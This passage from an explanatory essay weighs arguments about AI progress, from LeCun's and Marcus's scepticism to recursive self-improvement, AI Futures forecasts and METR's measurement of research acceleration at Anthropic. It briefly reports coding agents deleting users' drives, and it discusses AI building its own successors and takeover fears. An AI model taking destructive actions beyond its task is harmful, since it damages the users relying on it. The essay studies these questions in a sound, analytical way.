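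鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese news report from 2026, sets out Yann LeCun's reasoning in the most detail. He argues that language consists of a limited number of separate symbols, so a model can learn it by predicting the next symbol and checking whether it was right. The physical world is continuous and uncertain, and nobody can divide it into symbols in the same way. LeCun thinks language models therefore have two defects that developers can't patch.

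- They don't simulate what an action would do. A person about to cross a road imagines whether a car will come. A language model can describe the danger, but in LeCun's view it is repeating patterns from its training text. He gives the example of asking whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because it is close, although the car has to get there too.
- They don't plan by searching through possible actions. When a model reasons step by step, LeCun argues, it compares which passage sounds more like a good plan, and never works out how the world would change if somebody carried the plan out.

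LeCun also bases an argument on the quantity of data. At a summit in India in February, he estimated that all public text on the internet is about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly the visual information a child takes in by the age of four, or half an hour of YouTube uploads, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. If the child is awake for 11 hours a day, the estimate implies about 1.7 megabytes of visual information a second. He concluded that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence.

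However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Visual data changes little from one moment to the next, while text is already condensed from people's experience. Children who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence, though they learn about the physical world through touch, sound and movement. The leading models also no longer learn from text alone, so the argument applies best to older, text-only models.

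Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who built the image collection ImageNet and cofounded the start-up World Labs, makes a related argument. According to Mint's summary, she calls today's language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they don't understand three-dimensional space. She advocates "spatial intelligence" and large world models that can reason about and interact with the real world. Li objects to what models have learned about, and LeCun also objects to how they learn, so far more video and robot data might satisfy her but not him.

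LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has a model predict an abstract description of what happens next, without the unpredictable details. For example, if someone pushes an open bottle full of water, an onlooker knows that it may tip over but can't predict which way it will fall or how light will reflect off it. LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter model built this way, succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, in which a program pushes a T-shaped block into position. That is evidence that the method works on a small problem, one much simpler than clearing a kitchen table.

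The results of 2026 haven't changed LeCun's mind. In November, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said a famous mathematical proof marked the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun replied that cars still lacked level-5 autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere a person could without human help. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes people who disagreed. One pointed out that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. Another said driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people.

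The objection about training is awkward for LeCun because he made much the same point in February, when he counted what a child sees in four years as data. He could answer that very little of what the teenager saw was about driving. The teenager learned how objects move in general and applied that to driving, while car companies have billions of hours of driving data and still haven't reached level 5. That is a good answer, but it makes his claim one about efficient learning, and a system that learns inefficiently might still reach the same level.

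Some of LeCun's broader statements have held up less well. In February he said that agents can't exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models can't do this. Yet agents built on language models now complete hours of programming and research work. LeCun replies that software is unusually forgiving because people can check code after the model writes it, and that coding agents have still deleted users' drives by mistake. In February he also named mathematics, code and law as fields where language itself supports the reasoning, so success there doesn't contradict him. But those fields make up a large share of the work that companies most want to automate, so AI could take over much of the work people do at a desk even if he is right about robots and cats.

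### Reliability and learning on the job

Gary Marcus has followed Astra and its successors more closely than LeCun has, and has conceded more. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he accepted reports that the model was a genuine advance. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it had written itself compact notes on the state of each game, including which way a part was facing and how long each mechanism was. Marcus calls this a symbolic world model, which he had campaigned for over nearly a decade, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see one in an OpenAI product. But he called the robustness of the ability "THE key question" and suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

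Astra's play is also evidence about LeCun's claim. A player who doesn't know the rules has to work out what each move does, and Astra usually needed fewer moves than the typical human tester. It probably couldn't have done this without predicting, in some sense, the consequences of its actions. However, the games have fixed rules and clear states, so they are much more like language than like driving on a wet road at night.

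Robustness matters because small error rates accumulate. If a job takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. A model can therefore look nearly perfect in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. Optimists can reply that a modest improvement per step produces a large one over the whole job, and that a model that checks its own work can recover from some of its errors.

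Marcus thinks AI does best where a computer can check the answer. On October 6, OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results from an unpublished model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus said this could be a real step toward AGI or only a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the procedure or the failure rate. The failure rate matters because a model that proves most of the theorems it attempts has a very different ability from one that proves a few in a million.

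The Riemann hypothesis soon gave him a harder case. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 to describe the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's Claude model. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, which would be a good reason for suspicion if the claim rested only on the company's word. But Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs said they had "full confidence" in it, according to *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026).

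Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days later but didn't change his conclusion. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argued that AI couldn't have found the proof alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. He reasoned that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. This shows that Claude isn't AGI if AGI requires independence, but it reveals little about how much of the mathematics Claude did, and Alpöge himself gave the model more of the credit. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told the news agency AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

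Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite lesson. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus agree that AI gains most where someone can check the answer, but disagree about how much work that covers. Yudkowsky includes AI research, since a developer can measure whether a new model is better. If he is right, weakness at open-ended work might not slow AI for long, because models could help to build successors without that weakness. Yudkowsky also noted that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the problem to last until 2035, so a mathematical result that looks ten years away may come sooner.

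Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, has given the most specific timeline. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put AGI about a decade away. He listed ordinary engineering problems that researchers would have to work through, none of which he called impossible. For example, models were poor at operating a computer and didn't keep learning. A new employee improves at a job by doing it, but developers normally fix a model's internal settings before release, so it gains no lasting skill from its work. Notes kept between sessions help it remember facts but are a weak substitute for practice.

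Karpathy made that estimate before any of the 2026 results. OpenAI has since listed computer use among Astra's improvements, so researchers have made progress on at least one of the problems he cited. His decade ends in late 2035, shortly before the early 2036 date by which Amodei gives 90% odds of a "country of geniuses", so his estimate is less sceptical than it sounds. Amodei expects the event much sooner, but someone planning a career or a power station might prepare for either forecast in much the same way.

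### Fast inventions with slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society, rather than as a coming superintelligence, almost a new species. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, and their argument does not depend on any shortcoming in language models.

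Their argument divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, follows one case through the sequence:

1. Researchers invent a method or give it new capabilities, as they did with large language models.
2. Companies turn the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters find uses for the product. Individuals start to make simple apps for themselves.
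4. People and institutions adapt to it. Software might eventually become so cheap to make that everyone has programs built for their own needs.

Capability benchmarks measure only the first step. Narayanan says there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful. Each later step has its own delays. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has to test it on its own patients, train its staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and perhaps reorganise a department. A better model shortens some of this work but barely reduces the time that regulators, insurers and doctors take to trust it. Newman disagrees with much of the rest of this argument, but he estimated in 2024 that if companies stopped developing new models, people would still need a decade to find all the uses for the existing ones.

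The usual reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption, which is close to Patel's point about hiring AI workers. This is a serious objection to the third step and part of the fourth. It is weaker for decisions that people keep for themselves, such as whether to license a drug or let a machine sign a contract. How slowly AI takes effect may depend on how many of those decisions people keep.

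The 2026 results don't bear directly on this view, for a reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave before most of those results came out. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their minds about the whole course of AI. The same reasoning applies to an impressive result. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an achievement at the first step, and Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about how long the later steps take.

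### What would prove the claims wrong

Investors gain from calling AI early, as the first section described, and so do some of the sceptics. LeCun raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Greycroft, whose cofounder Dana Settle is among the investors who call AI early, was one of the firms that led the round. The belief that AI is early is a good reason to invest in language models if they still have far to go, and an equally good reason to invest in their replacement. Readers can have a stake in the answer too. A May 2026 critique, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong. LeCun held his view of language models before he had a company to fund,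 and people often invest in what they already believe.

A more serious difficulty is that the claim that AI is "early" is almost impossible to refute without an endpoint. Supporters can take a disappointing new model as a sign that AI has a long way to go, and an astonishing one as a sign that it is still improving rapidly. A defender can fairly answer that electrification was still early in the 1890s, even though nobody then could have said what it would look like when finished. But people could recognise that it was early only afterwards, which is little help to someone who has to decide now.

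In an older letter, *AGI Progress Report*, the computer scientist and educator Andrew Ng described the previous year's advances as one year of progress in what might be a 50- or 100-year journey to AI that can learn any intellectual task a human or animal can. If that journey were a nine-inning game, the first inning would last between five and a half and eleven years. Ng also recalled Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. Both systems led some people to expect more of the underlying technology than it could do. That is a good reason not to judge AI's progress from one spectacular result, though each system did a much narrower job than today's models.

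Someone who believes that AI lacks an essential ingredient should be able to say what a system without it will never do. LeCun predicted that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone, although the solution might not be ready, as 鉅亨網 reports. This is a weak test of what machines can do, because it concerns people's opinions. Taken literally, the prediction is also almost certain to fail, since in late November 2026 Musk was announcing superintelligence and many of LeCun's critics were more confident in current methods than before.

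A robot would be a better test. If a machine running on a descendant of today's language models could tidy an unfamiliar house as well as an eight-year-old, with little training for the task, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's argument. He would have to say beforehand which designs count as language models, because such a robot would probably have learned from video and its own movements, and he could otherwise call it a world model and claim the success. Marcus has already done something similar with Astra, treating an achievement by a company he criticises as support for his own proposal. He may be right, since the notes do resemble what he asked for. But critics who count both the failures and the successes of the same models as support for their view need to say what result would count against it.

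Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up a list of ten criteria, and Marcus estimated in September that Astra might meet one or two of them, Diario TI reports. People can count how many of the criteria each new model meets even if they don't accept the list as a definition of AGI. Karpathy's forecast of a decade runs to 2035, and a model that learned a job by doing it years before then would be an early sign that the forecast was too long. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to revise their view if whole industries reorganised around AI within a few years. Ball's claim is the quickest to check, because companies release new models every few months and customers have to decide each time whether the old one is good enough.

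## Why others hold that AI will soon do its own research

LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy each point to something that AI can't yet do. Other observers think most of those gaps may not last long, because AI that is good at just one job, AI research, could help close the rest. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not match all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous.

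These observers expect recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better successors, which then do the same. A very fast rise in capability caused by RSI would be an intelligence explosion.

### From coding to a feedback loop

The argument starts with programming, because AI already does much of it. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems in May 2026, and the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Google's reported gains are much smaller. Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that the Chrome, Ads and Search teams used the Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. The two companies' figures cover different periods and kinds of team,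 and neither shows how much faster research went, because engineers with AI may produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

The next step in research is running experiments. A researcher has to turn an idea into a program, run it, find out why it failed and compare the results, and an agent that can program can do much of this work. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Models scored 20% in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Reproducing a result is easier than finding one, though, because the paper already contains the idea and the answer.

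People would then still choose what to try, which takes research taste. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists other, less well-known jobs that people do, such as finding or generating new training data, building the systems used to scale small models up into large ones, and checking that the finished model won't cause harm. Some of these jobs are harder to automate than others. OpenAI is nevertheless giving priority to recursive self-improvement and to automating research on AI safety, according to Pachocki, who writes that the company could probably make its models better at mathematical research.

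Once AI does most AI research, each better model should make the next one arrive sooner, unless the difficulty of making models grows faster than the research speeds up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first generation takes 12 months, each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each successor needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.2/1.5, or 9.6 months, the third takes 7.7 and the fourth 6.1. Ten generations take about four and a half years, instead of ten years at the original pace.

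If each successor instead needs 1.6 times as much research, the intervals grow to 12.8 months, then 13.7, and the loop slows down even with AI doing all the work. For automation to produce an explosion, each generation must speed up research by more than the next generation's added difficulty slows it down. Researchers call it a "software-only singularity" when better software achieves this without extra chips.

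In that case, AI could progress far more after people hand over the research than it did before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says RSI has begun in earnest once progress can be expected to keep accelerating through what would previously have been many years' worth of advances. The inning count then depends on whether it covers only the human-led period or also what follows. Suppose AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the human-led period will have lasted 61 months, of which 48 have passed, so it has just entered its eighth inning. Suppose also that AI then adds what people would have achieved in 40 years at the old pace. AI has so far made about four of 45 years' worth of progress, or 9%, and is in its first inning. Ng's 50- or 100-year journey also puts AI near the start, but in this scenario AI would cover most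 of the distance in a small fraction of that time.

### What people inside the companies say

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said recursive self-improvement (RSI) was "starting to happen" across the industry. In a second essay, on November 30, he wrote that today's AI can't build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So "RSI" can mean that AI speeds up human researchers, which is already happening, or that it replaces them, which isn't. Mint reports that Amodei's cofounder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

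Pachocki says that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). If development stays on its current path, he expects the systems of the next few years to make jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones and to drive more and more of their own development, but he gives no more specific date.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The cautiously worded statement says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict. In *Should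 we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan take the letter to imply that companies are close to full automation, which is stronger than its text. Some signatories went that far in personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that can beat even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion".

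The record of what Google's leaders said in October is less clear. A personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, quotes Google cofounder Sergey Brin as saying on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also reports that on Alphabet's earnings call two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said he expected RSI to speed up progress over the next 12 months. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) also reports that executives linked rapid improvement to RSI. Free Press Journal reports the same 12-month expectation but does not attribute it to RSI. All three accounts paraphrase the call, so they are decent evidence that Pichai expects AI to keep speeding up Google's work, but weaker evidence that he called this RSI.

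These people know things outsiders don't, including how well unreleased models perform. They also have reasons to exaggerate. According to Outlook Business, Marcus said that Anthropic's call in June for an option to pause AI was rhetoric that required no sacrifice from the company ahead of its stock market debut. His suspicion is plausible for one company's announcement, but less convincing as an explanation of why employees of rival companies made a request together.

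The bigger problem is that these statements are vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which predates most of them, gave Anthropic some credit for making a forecast but said a clearer definition and predictions for the period before it came due would have helped. A statement that RSI is "starting to happen" is also vague, since it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

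### The AI Futures forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project makes testable forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for SAR had previously been around 2030.

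Their main reason was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and that AI may have caused about 80% of the speed-up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this estimate. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that using AI in research makes progress 1.7 times as fast, apart from any increase in compute or staff. One can get this number by multiplying speed-ups, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. That rate would put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of an intelligence explosion.

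They then used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

- They extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI's research taste reaches the level of a SAR, assuming no further speed-up from automation. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters.
- They took people's own reports of how much AI adds to their work and extended them along an exponential curve, which gives mid-2028. They suspect that an exponential is too cautious but that the reports may be too rosy.
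- They extended the trends in a graph from Anthropic, which tracks the share of its research and development tasks at each of several levels of automation. This gives late 2027, again without any extra speed-up.
- They looked at how much each added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies AI's contribution to software research. That multiplier has been growing, and extending its growth in a straight line gives December 2027 if people's reports are accurate. If AI contributed nothing meaningful until 12 months ago, the growth must have been steeper, and the date moves to July 2027.
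- They consulted a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if a software-only singularity happens. A SAR would then arrive sometime in 2027.
- They ran their own AI Futures Model, in which AI automates coding, then research taste, and then sets off an intelligence explosion, as *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) explains. They kept only the simulated histories with an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date for a SAR in those is February 2027. Requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well makes the dates later, because it implies slower growth than most of those histories have.

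Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they don't count as five separate confirmations, because several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same conversion gives an AI-attributable acceleration of only 1.23. That would remove most of the surprise, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

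The forecasters themselves were very surprised. In August, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines were only slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Lifland and colleagues now admit that an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their August models, Daniel Kokotajlo's. They looked for the error but call their analysis highly preliminary.

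The model had given less than a 4% chance to a measurement in this range, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the simulated histories that agree with the measurement assumes that the error is in the model. Those histories also lie at the far edge of the model's original forecast. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026, when OpenAI said that its agents rarely did high-level planning. Agents may be able to do more planning than people ask of them, but the February date still deserves less weight than the straight-line estimate of July or September, which needs fewer assumptions.

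Others who follow the same evidence disagree about how strong a conclusion to draw from it. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a SAR in 2027 is a little below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

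### Chips, judgement and short trends

A shortage of compute may limit research before a shortage of ideas does. Testing a new training method requires training models, which takes chips. If AI gave a company ten times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments. People who expect RSI concede part of this. Pachocki writes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. Anthropic's June post, as Outlook Business summarises it, said that chip production, power grids and bandwidth may now limit progress more than intelligence does.

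A simple formula shows how the limit could work. Suppose that

progress = √(labour × compute)

If progress grows with the square root of research labour when compute is fixed, making progress 1.7 times as fast takes 1.7², or 2.9, times the labour. This is why, as Lifland and colleagues stress, speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Making progress five times as fast would take 25 times the labour. Progress may depend on labour more or less strongly than a square root implies, but under any formula of this type it can still speed up greatly, while a runaway acceleration is harder without more chips.

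People who expect runaway progress reply that better research taste would mean fewer wasted experiments, so the same chips would produce more useful results. Pachocki also expects AI to improve the hardware it runs on. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding most relevant to this objection.

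Research judgement may also lag behind coding. Tests can check a program within minutes, but a bad research direction can take up months of work before anyone is sure it was bad. Pachocki says current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Naam finds the same gap inside OpenAI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly there than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results implied.

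If people have to keep making the judgements, there is a limit to how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that judgement takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI does everything else instantly. Projects would then finish five times as fast, and further improvements in coding couldn't make them faster. That would be an extraordinary change, but people would still be leading the research. One reply, which extends Yudkowsky's point about testable work, is that developers could train AI's research taste on the measured results of experiments. But that feedback is slow and expensive compared with running a program's tests, so AI's taste could well improve more slowly than its coding has.

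The evidence of acceleration also covers a short period, since Amodei dates the change to roughly the summer of 2026. Over a few months, a single jump to a higher but steady pace looks much like the start of a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a precedent for such a jump. It found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to a new method, reasoning models, rather than to AI speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz adds that past observations are noisy and that small changes in the acceleration of an exponential can move a date dramatically.

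But the forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on continued acceleration. The straight-line method assumes only that progress keeps its recent pace, and it still gives July or September. The forecast does depend on a good estimate of how much research taste AI still lacks, which is Newman's problem of distance again. If the pace holds and nothing close to a SAR exists by the end of 2028, the distance was probably greater than Lifland and colleagues think. Mowshowitz says that outcome would surprise him but not shock him.

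## Is progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Progress could have sped up without AI being the main cause, since a company can also speed it up by hiring researchers, buying chips or finding a better way to train models.

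### The change of pace in 2024

Most of the public evidence that AI progress has sped up concerns 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of about 8. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% starting in October 2024.

Anyone free to choose where to split a series of scores can usually find a place where the second part looks steeper than the first. In April 2026, Epoch AI applied a stricter test. It fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line (a constant pace) and a hyperbola (which keeps getting steeper), then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. A more flexible curve almost always matches the data it was fitted to more closely, so only the left-out results can show whether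 the extra flexibility captures something real.

Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up, relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward, on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, the best predictor was two separate straight lines, the second steeper than the first. That pattern suggests a jump to a faster but steady pace, which fits Epoch's explanation that reasoning models caused it. If AI were speeding up its own development, progress should look more like the hyperbola, although it is hard to tell a gentle curve from a sharp bend in a few years of noisy scores.

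Epoch's study came out too early to cover the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster. Epoch's scores for public models show little sign of a second acceleration. The top score rose 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, barely faster than the rate since 2024. The case for a second acceleration therefore depends mostly on what METR saw inside Anthropic.

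### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

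The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data that outsiders almost never see. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the data included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- the history of how efficiently Anthropic turned compute into capability, both in the first stage of training and in later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts
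- training compute, headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- the volume of code, the cost of running AI agents, and internal surveys on how much AI helped each team

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That comparison period begins at about the time of the acceleration Epoch found in 2024, so METR's doubling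 would be in addition to it.

The result depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. Mowshowitz concedes that without the internal models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's own analysis placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, only about one point above it.

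Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already given an acceleration of 1.7 without the additional models. METR said its own figure was higher because it included those newer, unreleased models. If Anthropic released them, other researchers could test the claim more directly by running the same benchmarks themselves.

### What a doubled rate amounts to

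Suppose a company's models score 140 on an index like Epoch's in October 2025 and have been gaining 14 points a year (both numbers are invented). At that rate, they would reach 154 in October 2026. At 1.9 times that rate, they would gain 26.6 points and reach 166.6, a score they would otherwise reach in about September 2027. The company would then be about 11 months ahead of its old schedule.

Across the confidence interval, that lead ranges from six months, at 1.5 times the old rate, to nearly 22 months, at 2.8 times. METR's own comparison uses dates. Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani.

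A doubled rate of improvement doesn't mean that the models are twice as good. For example, a time horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in two years. At twice that rate, it doubles every four months and grows 64-fold over the same period.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Settling the question would require comparing Anthropic with a second Anthropic that had the same staff and chips but no AI assistance, which nobody can do. METR instead considered what else had changed and estimated how much of the acceleration was left to attribute to AI.

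METR's firmest conclusion is that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. Anthropic was already adding training compute before October 2025, and that growth still contributes to better models, but compute would have had to grow faster than before to make the trend steeper. Several other explanations remain possible, such as more researchers, more chips for experiments, better data or a new training method. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

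The writer Benjamin Todd had reached a similar conclusion before METR's study. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he judged that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview.

METR describes AI mainly as an assistant in this work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's report says AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life", meaning early indications that it might soon be able to.

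The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 matches the doubled pace raised to the power 0.8, AI's share of the speedup. Exponents are used because causes that speed up research usually multiply. By this method, AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 2. Assigning AI 80% of the extra speed would give 1.8, so the method matters much less than the estimates of the overall pace and AI's share. The table shows how much AI speeds up progress for other values within METR's range.

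| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 | 3.00 |

A forecaster could accept everything METR says and still choose a figure well below or well above 1.7. The calculation also assumes that AI did not speed up research in the comparison period. If AI already made research 1.1 times as fast in 2024 and 2025, its full effect today would be 1.74 × 1.1, or about 1.9.

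### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower or vaguer estimates before METR's report. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests were nearly saturated and no longer measured all the improvement. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz.

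METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless with uncertainty this wide, and a reader of the public report could easily have imagined something like 1.3.

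The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the policy and the report, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

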